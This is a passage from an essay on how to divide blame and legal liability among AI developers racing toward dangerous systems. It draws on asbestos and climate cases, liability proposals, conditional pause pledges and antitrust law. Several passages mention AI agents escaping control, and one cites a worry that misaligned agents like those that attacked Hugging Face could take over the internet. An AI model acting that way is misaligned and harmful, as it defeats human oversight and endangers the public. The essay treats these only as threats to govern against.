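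In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer that had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease was liable for the full loss. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a cancer it hadn't caused, but he thought leaving the victims with nothing would be more unjust.

The judgment supports the view that a company can contribute by exposing people to danger, even if nobody can show that it caused the eventual harm. But the court applied that view only to people who were already ill. A colleague who breathed the same dust but stayed healthy could not claim for the exposure.

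Four years later, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court changed how much such an employer had to pay. Vernon Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers and while self-employed. One employer was insolvent, and Corus, the successor to the other, argued that it shouldn't have to pay all the damages. Most of the judges agreed. They reasoned that an employer held liable for creating a risk should pay only in proportion to its share of that risk, which a court could estimate from how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker.

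Suppose a family's claim is worth £200,000, and three employers created 50, 30 and 20 percent of the risk. If all three can pay, the family receives £200,000 under either rule. If the first two have gone out of business and left no insurance, the third must pay the full £200,000 under the *Fairchild* rule. Under the *Barker* rule it owes only £40,000, and the family loses the other £160,000. A judge choosing between full and divided liability therefore also decides who bears the loss when a company can't pay.

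Many asbestos employers had disappeared by 2006, and Parliament reversed the *Barker* decision within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, every responsible employer is again liable for a mesothelioma victim's whole loss, but an employer that pays can recover contributions from the others. The Act therefore combines two of the moral rules of division.

Full liability can be harsh on a small contributor. In 2011 Britain's Supreme Court applied the rule to a company whose factory had raised an office worker's risk of mesothelioma by 18 percent over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The company was liable for all the damages, even though about 85 percent of her total risk came from elsewhere.

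The judges' decision in *Barker* in May 2006 and Parliament's reversal of it in July changed how much protection the law gave to victims. Neither changed how blameworthy the employers were, because they had exposed their workers decades earlier.

### Shell and the other sellers

Climate change is a closer match to AI risk than drugs or asbestos. The contributors are spread around the world, the people in danger are often not their customers, and much of the harm lies in the future. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 percent between 2019 and 2030. The order included emissions from customers who burned the fuel Shell sold. It was the first ruling to make a private company reduce its effect on the climate, according to *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* (Clark, 2026).

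The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order against Shell, but held that Shell and other companies that contribute significantly to climate change, and have the power to help fight it, have a duty to limit their emissions even if no statute tells them to. The judges considered how serious the danger is, how much the company contributed to it and what it can do about it. They expected more of Shell than of most companies because it had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century.

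The claim failed partly because the judges couldn't determine what percentage cut this duty required of Shell. The 45 percent cut was a worldwide average, which didn't mean every company had to cut by that much. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, Shell's emissions would rise while the world's might fall. Estimates of how much oil use had to fall by 2030 ranged from about 28 to 52 percent, and the judges wouldn't impose any one figure on Shell.

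The judges also accepted a version of the argument that if Shell didn't sell the fuel, someone else would. Only about a third of Shell's reported customer emissions came from oil and gas it had produced, and the rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Shell could therefore have obeyed the order just by reselling less, but another trader would have sold the same fuel to the same customers, and total emissions would have stayed the same. Shell's economic expert pointed to the energy trader Enron, whose bankruptcy in 2001 affected the market for immediate delivery of oil for only a few months.

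Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, replied with research on American oil and gas. The research estimated that if the United States stopped issuing new licenses to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels for each barrel the country didn't produce, because other producers would replace only part of the lost output. The judges didn't think this helped, because it concerned a whole country's production, and rivals can replace one company's resales more easily. They also thought it too speculative to assume that the order would make other companies invest less in fossil fuels.

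The judges accepted the argument about other sellers as a reason to refuse the order, because Dutch law requires claimants to show that they would benefit from what they ask for, and Shell could have obeyed the order without helping anyone. Shell still has a duty to reduce emissions, and the judges didn't rule on whether the argument is a good moral excuse. They presented it as an additional reason for rejecting the claim, though the law firm Loyens & Loeff considers it central to their reasoning.

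The difference between reselling and producing matters for AI too. If a cloud company stopped offering access to another developer's model, customers could get the same model elsewhere within a day. A developer that decides not to train a more capable model is closer to an oil company that leaves a new field unopened. Rivals may eventually offer a comparable model, but they have to develop it first. The Dutch judges said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty, but the case didn't require them to decide whether they did. Milieudefensie has since sued Shell again, this time over its plans to produce more gas (NL Times, *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production*, 2026).

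The 2024 judgment is still the latest ruling in the original case, though the Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on May 22, 2026. Fruytier and Cox (2026) argued for the claimants in *Notes of the Oral Arguments* that uncertainty about the right percentage did not justify imposing none, because even the scenarios most favorable to oil and gas required a cut of about 30 percent. This is a strong point, and it applies equally to an AI developer whose contribution nobody can measure exactly. But it doesn't fully answer the appeal judges, because a figure for the whole oil and gas industry may not suit one company's mix of products.

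Milieudefensie (2026) said the two sides would exchange one more round of written arguments, and an independent adviser would then give an opinion before the court ruled. Donovan (2026) said in *Big Oil on Trial* that the case was still undecided in October. A judgment is expected between April and September 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026*.

TotalEnergies argued before a Paris court that climate change, as a global problem with many causes, fell outside a French law that makes large companies plan for serious risks to people and the environment. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument on June 25, 2026. Like the Dutch judges, the court recognized a duty but declined to prescribe a particular path for reducing emissions. Rocha's *From Causation to Contribution* (2026) interprets the decision as a move toward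 holding companies accountable for contributing to environmental harm. That interpretation seems right about the duty, but the decision leaves it largely unclear how much a company has to do.

### A 0.47 percent share of a flood defence

In 2015 the Peruvian farmer and mountain guide Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE. His house in the city of Huaraz lies below a lake that has grown as a glacier melted, and he feared that ice or rock would fall into the lake and flood the city. By one estimate, RWE had produced 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the start of the industrial era. Lliuya wanted it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the city, or about €17,000.

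RWE argued that no single emitter could be liable for a problem with so many contributors. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected that argument, even though RWE's share of emissions was less than half a percent. It held that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection in proportion to its share, before any damage had happened and even if the threatened property was on the other side of the world.

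Lliuya lost for a different reason. The court's experts estimated about a 1 percent chance that a flood would reach his house in the next 30 years, and they expected any water that did to be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. The judges concluded that the danger to his house was not concrete enough, and they allowed no further appeal.

A 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills millions of people could still matter, because it is far worse than the 1 percent chance of minor damage to one house that the court found too small. But the case does show what a claimant would have to prove. Experts could study the lake, the slopes above it and the path of the water. Nobody can yet model how an AI system might escape control that precisely, so a judge might reject a claim about it for lack of evidence even if the true risk were high.

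### Measuring one company's climate damage

Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin went further than Lliuya's lawyers, who had relied on a share of emissions. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), they estimated the economic damage individual fossil fuel companies had done through extreme heat. They simulated the climate with all historical emissions, then without one company's emissions, including those from the fuel it had sold. They translated the difference in warming into changes in the hottest days of the year in each region, then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate how much income people had lost.

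"Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability" found that heat linked to the emissions of 111 large producers cost the world economy about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's emissions very likely accounted for between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. Much of the loss fell on hot, poor countries that had emitted little.

The calculation applies the but-for test to one company among many, which seemed impossible in the campfire case. The test works here because each additional ton of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, whoever emits it. A company therefore can't argue that the others' emissions would have done the same harm without its own. Developers' contributions to AI risk have no common unit like a ton of carbon dioxide, and the risk may depend on a flaw they share or on how they react to one another. A similar study of AI companies would first have to estimate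 these effects.

Callahan and Mankin also leave the Shell argument unanswered, because they remove one company's emissions and keep everyone else's the same. If a company's emissions did $1 trillion of damage, but rivals would have replaced 40 to 80 percent of its fuel had it never existed, the world would have been only about $200 to $600 billion better off without it. That range is the company's marginal contribution after rivals respond, although the fuel it sold still did the full $1 trillion of damage.

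Such studies may not lead to payments soon. The US Supreme Court is considering whether communities in Colorado can sue ExxonMobil and Suncor for climate damage under state law, in a case that began in 2018. Governments can also step in before the courts decide. According to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy*, New Zealand's government decided to end companies' liability for climate harm by legislation before a case could come to trial. The British Parliament, by contrast, intervened to help asbestos victims.

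### Making AI developers pay for one another

According to Lawfare, ordinary liability law already requires AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care that their systems don't injure people or damage property. Two proposed American state laws would add to that duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would let victims recover their whole loss from any responsible company involved in building or supplying an AI product. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

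These rules mainly concern the companies behind one product. If a developer's model causes a catastrophe, the rules don't extend liability to the rivals whose competition made that developer hurry. They also can't make a company pay more than it has. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposed a way to deal with both problems.

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that the company that caused a catastrophe should pay first. If the damage exceeded what it could pay, or some other fixed amount, all the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Regulators might estimate a company's riskiness from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The idea comes from American insurance, where state schemes make healthy insurers pay the claims of those that fail. Friedman argues that the plan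 would leave more money for victims and give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

Suppose company A has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe and could pay only $500 billion. The other companies would owe the remaining $1.5 trillion. If B's share of that is 20 percent, it would owe $300 billion, so A's risk costs B an average of $3 billion. Now suppose B has invented a safety technique that would halve A's risk. B would save an average of $1.5 billion by giving it to A. Without the scheme, B might prefer to keep the technique to itself. (All these numbers are invented.)

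Friedman hopes that companies would monitor each other, share safety research and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund, as many large, competing American law firms have done. This would change the race, because one company's recklessness would become expensive for all the others.

The effect may be weaker than he hopes. In the example, A stands to lose its $500 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme makes A more careful only if its rivals put pressure on it or if being safer reduces its share of other companies' bills. B also has too little incentive to share its technique, because sharing would save the whole group $7.5 billion but B would get only a fifth of that. If sharing would cost B $2 billion in lost customers, B would keep the technique to itself, even though sharing it would leave the group better off. The companies could solve this by paying B for the technique, if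 they could agree on a price.

Monitoring is also difficult because companies keep their best models and many of their safeguards secret, and rivals that exchanged such information might break competition law. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a large, cautious developer could owe more than a small, reckless one and would gain little by becoming more cautious. Basing liability on size might still discourage companies from growing quickly.

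American lawmakers would also have trouble collecting from Chinese developers. If only American companies had to pay, they might fall behind rivals outside the scheme, whose risks they could do little to control. Some disasters would cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt every company in the scheme, a larger one would cost them nothing more. He acknowledges that his plan would not eliminate catastrophic risk or solve every coordination problem.

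A company could also owe billions under Friedman's plan without having done anything wrong. The court made both hunters pay because both had been careless, whereas the plan would charge even a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution and urged its rivals to do the same. That may be a sensible price for taking part in a dangerous industry, but having to pay it would not show that the developer deserved blame.

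### Risks that have not yet hurt anyone

Summers, Sindell and the asbestos workers had all been injured before their cases began. Lliuya and Milieudefensie went to court to prevent harm, and both lost, even though the judges accepted that a company could have a duty to people it endangered. Someone trying to stop an AI developer before a catastrophe would face the difficulties from both cases in proving that the danger was concrete enough and that an order against one company would reduce it.

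Compensation also requires people who can claim it and a company that can pay, and a catastrophe that killed most of humanity might leave neither. A developer already has reasons to want to survive, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it little further reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy the courts.

Judges also impose liability for reasons unrelated to blame. In Sindell's case, the majority pointed out that drug companies could insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers, while an injury might ruin the person who suffered it. This is a good reason to make a company pay, but a rich company doesn't deserve more blame than a poor one for the same act.

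Conversely, under most of these rules, a developer that knowingly took a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe but happened to harm nobody would owe nothing.

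## Weighing what each developer knew, chose and did about the race

A developer that is not legally liable may still deserve blame, and two developers that add the same risk may deserve very different amounts of it. For example, a company that ignores evidence of a flaw because a rival is a month ahead knowingly takes an avoidable risk, unlike one that tested its method thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

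### What the developer knew and could have done

The leading developers have been warned about the risk. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a company's chief executive believes this, the company is taking the risk knowingly, which is worse than taking it by mistake.

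Ignorance should excuse a developer only if it made a reasonable effort to find out about the danger. Otherwise, a company could avoid blame by not running tests. A company that skips the tests its rivals run, and so never learns that its agents try to escape, may be nearly as much to blame as one that ran the tests and ignored the results. If a developer sincerely thinks the danger is tiny, that lowers its blame if it has seriously considered the evidence against its view, but not if it believes this mainly because it is convenient.

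Blame also depends on what else the developer could have done. It usually has options between going at full speed and closing down, such as testing for longer, keeping a model from the public, spending more on safety research or staying slightly behind the leader. Amodei distinguishes steps that a company can take alone from those that need its rivals or governments. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company with access like an employee's. Shared limits on the speed of progress would require the rest of the industry to take part. A developer deserves more blame for neglecting what it could do alone than for failing to get an agreement that others refused.

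### How it treated rivals, the public and lawmakers

A developer's blame for making its rivals hurry depends on whether it could foresee the effect and had a good reason to cause it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others not only to compete on safety but also to join the race. Amodei admits that a company can improve its rivals' behavior to some extent without being in the lead. If he is right, the additional influence a company gains by leading justifies being first only if it outweighs the additional haste.

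Drawing a new company into the race can be worse than speeding up one already in it, because the newcomer may keep racing even if the developer that drew it in later slows down. The newcomer is to blame for joining, but that doesn't excuse a developer that knowingly helped it start.

Safeguards are easy to count twice, because they have already lowered the risk that a developer adds. Suppose one company's model would add 10 percentage points of risk without safeguards, and the company has cut this to 2. Another company's weaker model adds 2 points without safeguards, and the company could cut that to half a point for a few million dollars. Both companies add the same risk, but the second could have cheaply removed 1.5 points and didn't. The first has been more careful, though it still has to explain why it built the more dangerous model.

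Candor lets other people protect themselves. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and the company must disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These rules make it harder to hide bad news. A company that discloses a danger behaves better than one that hides it, but disclosure doesn't entitle it to impose that danger on others.

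A developer's actions on binding limits may matter most, because a law can restrain its rivals as well. In June 2026, Amodei worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how soon companies could use a new model to improve the next one. A developer that campaigns against such limits helps to keep everyone in the race. If it also says it would slow down if its rivals did, it is working against its own stated condition for slowing down.

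A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill. One test of whether its objections are honest is whether it proposes another rule that would bind it just as tightly.

### What a conditional promise is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made promises that depend on what their competitors do. Three of Anthropic's are in an appendix to its policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or which go with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself probably caused. Anthropic promises the following:

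- If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay its own models until its protections are at least as good as theirs.
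- If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose one careless rival is three months behind. The first promise to delay doesn't apply because a competitor will soon have such a model, and the second doesn't apply because that competitor isn't careful. So neither promise covers a close race against a reckless company, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

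Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Each promise takes effect only if there is clear or strong evidence, so the company can go ahead when it is uncertain. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay *unless* it had strong evidence that a careless rival was close. That would have been riskier for the company, which might have waited for months while a rival secretly caught up. But the promises it did make deserve less credit if the evidence is rarely clear enough for them to apply.

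Suppose a developer sincerely promises to pause if all its rivals pause. To use invented numbers, there is a 20 percent chance that they will, and a 25 percent chance that the developer can confirm it if they do. The promise then has only a 5 percent chance of leading to a pause. If inspections raised the chance of confirmation to 75 percent, the chance of a pause would rise to 15 percent. A developer that means what it says therefore has good reason to help set up inspections and to let inspectors in itself.

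Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar program in November 2026 with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such arrangements can work without legal force. He argues that bank supervisors have real power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas evaluators at an AI company may earn a fraction of what its staff earn and end up applying for jobs there. OpenAI's program includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which might make those jobs less tempting but don't give evaluators the power to stop anything the company does.

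OpenAI made its best-known promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, with the details to be settled case by case.

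It is unclear whether this promise still stands. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in April the company's chief executive had published new principles that, as Euronews (2026) noticed, don't mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the ones that guide its work.

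Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain what had happened to the most demanding one, its 2018 pledge to help other projects. Others can no longer rely on that pledge. Even in 2018 it was weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI would have decided which projects were close enough to building AGI, and careful enough, to qualify for its help.

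In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) uses "cheap talk" to describe announcements that a company can make without giving anything up and that nobody expects it to honor. He suggests that developers, cloud companies and governments file detailed plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act and what they would then do. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. He expects companies to resist, because vague promises leave them more room to bargain.

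The bond would have to be large. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a developer $10 billion, and that the developer cares only about money. If the authority were certain to notice a broken promise, a bond of slightly more than $10 billion would be enough. If the authority had only a 50% chance of noticing, the bond would have to exceed $20 billion. So a bond makes a promise more credible, but the authority still needs inspections.

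If a developer could break a conditional promise without losing anything, or without anyone being able to tell, the promise mainly shows that the developer knows what it ought to do.

### Credit for restraint that achieves little

In November 2026, Anthropic took steps on its own that forecasters expect to delay dangerous capabilities by days or weeks. Häggström found its 14-day waiting period almost laughable. He assumed, generously in his view, that there would be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point when Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each would give humanity 84 more days. He wrote that he would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but not to someone who could also choose to abandon the project.

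Häggström considers it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He finds it indefensible that Amodei, who would like to see waits of 60 to 90 days, won't adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same.

The principle is persuasive when one developer would postpone the disaster by waiting alone, but less helpful if a more reckless company would take the lead and bring it forward. Amodei also doesn't accept that he is on track to destroy the world. He thinks the danger depends on how developers build AI and can be very small if they choose well, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

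That is the best reply to Häggström, but it depends on Amodei being right about how much careful work can reduce the danger. It also leaves the company to decide when it has been proved wrong, and admitting that would mean giving up its business.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since he isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by making its rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

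The second objection is too broad. It would deny any company credit for adopting a safeguard early, since any such company gains when the law requires its rivals to adopt it too. A better test is whether Anthropic accepts limits that hurt it. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz says the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Holding back new models, as it has done since November, does at least hurt the company.

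If a short delay by one company hardly helps the public, then refusing such a delay hardly hurts it. Critics who call a two-week delay by Anthropic trivial therefore can't consistently treat OpenAI's failure to wait two weeks as grave. Häggström is consistent, because he blames Anthropic for rejecting much larger steps.

A company should get credit for a sacrifice even if it turns out to achieve little, because the sacrifice is evidence of how much the company cares about the danger. But the credit is limited if the company could have done far more good with the same sacrifice, for instance by moving computing power from its customers to safety research. Later restraint also can't cancel blame for risks the company has already taken.

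### Competitive pressure and duress

A developer may admit that it took too much risk but say that its rivals forced it to. This argument can be compared to duress, which can excuse someone who commits a crime because another person threatens them with death or serious injury and they have no reasonable way to avoid the threat. English law doesn't accept duress as an excuse for murder, or usually from people who chose to join a criminal gang and should have foreseen that its members might threaten them.

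Competition is a much weaker threat. A developer that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors, and at worst it will go bankrupt. Its executives won't die, and most could easily find other work. The people it endangers might lose their lives, and they have no say. Even if we counted bankruptcy as a company's death, few people would let a company risk strangers' lives to survive.

The developers also entered the race by choice. Amodei says he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" years before he helped to found Anthropic. OpenAI was already worried in 2018 that the last stage of development would become a competitive race without enough time for safety. Both companies could foresee the pressure they now complain about, much like the man who joined the gang.

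Anthropic might say that it is more like an undercover police officer who joins a gang to make it less dangerous. That comparison has some force, because we wouldn't blame the officer just for being there. But we would expect him to decide beforehand which crimes he would refuse to commit, and to have a way out. If he took part in every robbery to avoid suspicion, and grew rich on his share, his original purpose would excuse him less each year. A developer that joined the race to make it safer likewise needs limits that it will keep under pressure.

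Competitive pressure can lower a developer's blame without removing it. A company that shortens its tests because it would otherwise run out of money next month shows less indifference to the public than one that does so to increase an already large profit. The leader has the weakest claim to reduced blame, since it has the most room to slow down and puts the most pressure on the others.

### Whether the law prevents an agreement

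A developer that would rather slow down together with its rivals can say that agreeing to do so might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn agreements to limit output regardless of the reasons for them. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output.

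For a pause to work, companies need to commit to it, notify one another, check that everybody has complied and punish anyone who cheats. Each of these steps makes the pause legally dangerous because it helps to prove that an agreement exists. The companies also could not be sure that a safety defense would succeed. When an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

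A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of their paying subscribers, Scripps News reported in September 2026 (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of such cases can deter cooperation even when the companies would win.

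AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies allowed to agree to release fewer products could also use the agreement to raise prices or keep out newcomers.

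It is also unclear how much of an exemption the companies need. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether current law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation.

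Antitrust law therefore gives a developer a fair excuse for not having signed a private agreement to pause, but for little else. A company that decides by itself to delay a model has made no agreement, so it runs little risk under the Sherman Act. It can also support a law that makes every developer stop at a given level of danger, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. A developer can hardly blame antitrust law if it never asked anyone to clarify it. Anthropic asked for clarification in a 2024 submission to the US government.

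### The share that belongs to states

Governments take part in the race, regulate the companies in it, and are the only bodies that could bind all of them. A state that urges its companies to beat another country's adds to the pressure to hurry, much as a rival developer does. No single state can bind every developer, but the United States and China together could bind most of those that matter. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers should judge whether their systems are safe enough, and that countries should agree on the standard of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering it.

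Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those in their own field. They scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

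Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) each received a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant thought governance actors were even more responsible than private companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them.

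The experts also estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further measures. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to about 7 percent if governments and organizations took practical, cost-effective measures. If these estimates are even roughly right, a government that does nothing leaves much avoidable danger in place.

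These results don't measure blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to help and causal influence, and asked about all three at once. A government could score 5 for a problem it did nothing to create, because it has the power to fix it. Some of the experts had volunteered, so they may also have been more worried than others in their field, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Still, they gave two groups high scores for the same risk, which they could do because the scale didn't make them divide a fixed number of points.

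Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility spread over many groups can become an "accountability sink", where nobody accepts responsibility. Developers can say that governments should set the rules, while governments rely on developers to regulate themselves. Competition makes this worse by giving developers a reason to press for weaker rules.

A government's failure to regulate mostly adds a second culprit rather than lowering a developer's blame. If a town has no speed limit outside its school, the council is at fault, but a driver who races past the children is no less reckless. A missing rule matters more when it leaves a developer with worse options. Suppose a company adds 2 points of risk. It could remove half a point with better safeguards, but could remove the other 1.5 only by leaving the race, unless a law slowed everyone down. If the government rejects such a law despite the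 company's honest support, the company is somewhat less to blame for the 1.5 points, because leaving the race is now the only way to avoid them, but it is just as much to blame for the half point. A company that lobbied against the law gets no reduction in blame.

A government might reduce a developer's blame in two other ways. If it ordered the company to go faster and threatened to jail its executives, they would have a much better claim to duress than if they faced only competition. And if an elected government understood the danger and permitted the work, it would supply some of the public consent that developers otherwise lack. But that government couldn't consent for people in other countries, and its permission would mean little if the company had hidden the worst evidence.

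### Three invented developers

In a hypothetical race, a leader, a follower and a late entrant each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, including through their effect on how much the others rush. Lawmakers recently rejected a bill that would have made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next. The margin was so large that no company's lobbying affected the result.

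| | Leader | Follower | Late entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Its tests showed agents escaping control | Its tests showed the same | Ran no such tests, though it could have read about them |
| Alternatives | Could wait six months and still be first | Would fall far behind if it waited | Could have stayed out a year ago |
| Effect on rivals | Sets the pace with frequent launches | Makes the leader hurry, but also shares safeguards | Makes both hurry by cutting prices |
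| Safeguards | Cut testing from ten weeks to four | Tests for twelve weeks | Tests for one week |
| Candor | Left the worst results out of its reports | Published them | Published little, and had little to hide |
| Binding limits | Lobbied against the bill | Campaigned for it | Took no position |

The leader deserves more blame than the follower because it knew just as much and did worse in every other respect. A judge needn't decide whether candor matters more than safeguards, since the leader did worse on both. The leader tells reporters that it would gladly slow down if the others did, but it opposed the bill that would have forced them to. Its lobbying added no risk, because it didn't change the vote, but it does show that the company would rather race than accept a common limit.

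If the leader sincerely believed, on good evidence, that the bill would let a hostile state win the race, it would deserve less blame for opposing the bill. But it would have to stop claiming that only its rivals prevent it from slowing down, and it would still have no excuse for hiding its test results.

The late entrant is harder to rank. It joined when the dangers and the race were already public, so it can't use competitive pressure as an excuse, and its week of testing is the worst of the three. But it didn't deceive anyone about dangers it had found. It should bear less blame than the leader, because concealing a known danger is worse than failing to look for one. The difference may be small, though, and someone who thinks deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge might blame them equally.

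The follower bears the least blame, but it still bears some. It knows that its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and its progress makes the leader hurry. In its favor, it took the precautions it could, told the public what it had found and campaigned for a bill that would have limited it too. If its reasons for campaigning were partly selfish, it deserves less praise, but the bill would have protected people just as well.

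Turning this ranking into a total score, with marks out of five for each row, would be a mistake because a company could then make up for hiding a dangerous result by testing for a few more weeks. The total would also depend on how the judge drew the table, since splitting safeguards into three rows would triple their weight.

The follower's place in this ranking depends on the disputed premise that a developer may knowingly take part in a dangerous race to make it safer. Carlsmith accepts something like this. If Häggström is right that such a company must stop regardless of what its rivals do, the follower's care and candor count for much less, and its knowledge counts heavily against it. It might then deserve more blame than the entrant, which never found out what it was risking. The leader would still deserve the most blame, because it knew everything the follower knew and behaved worse.
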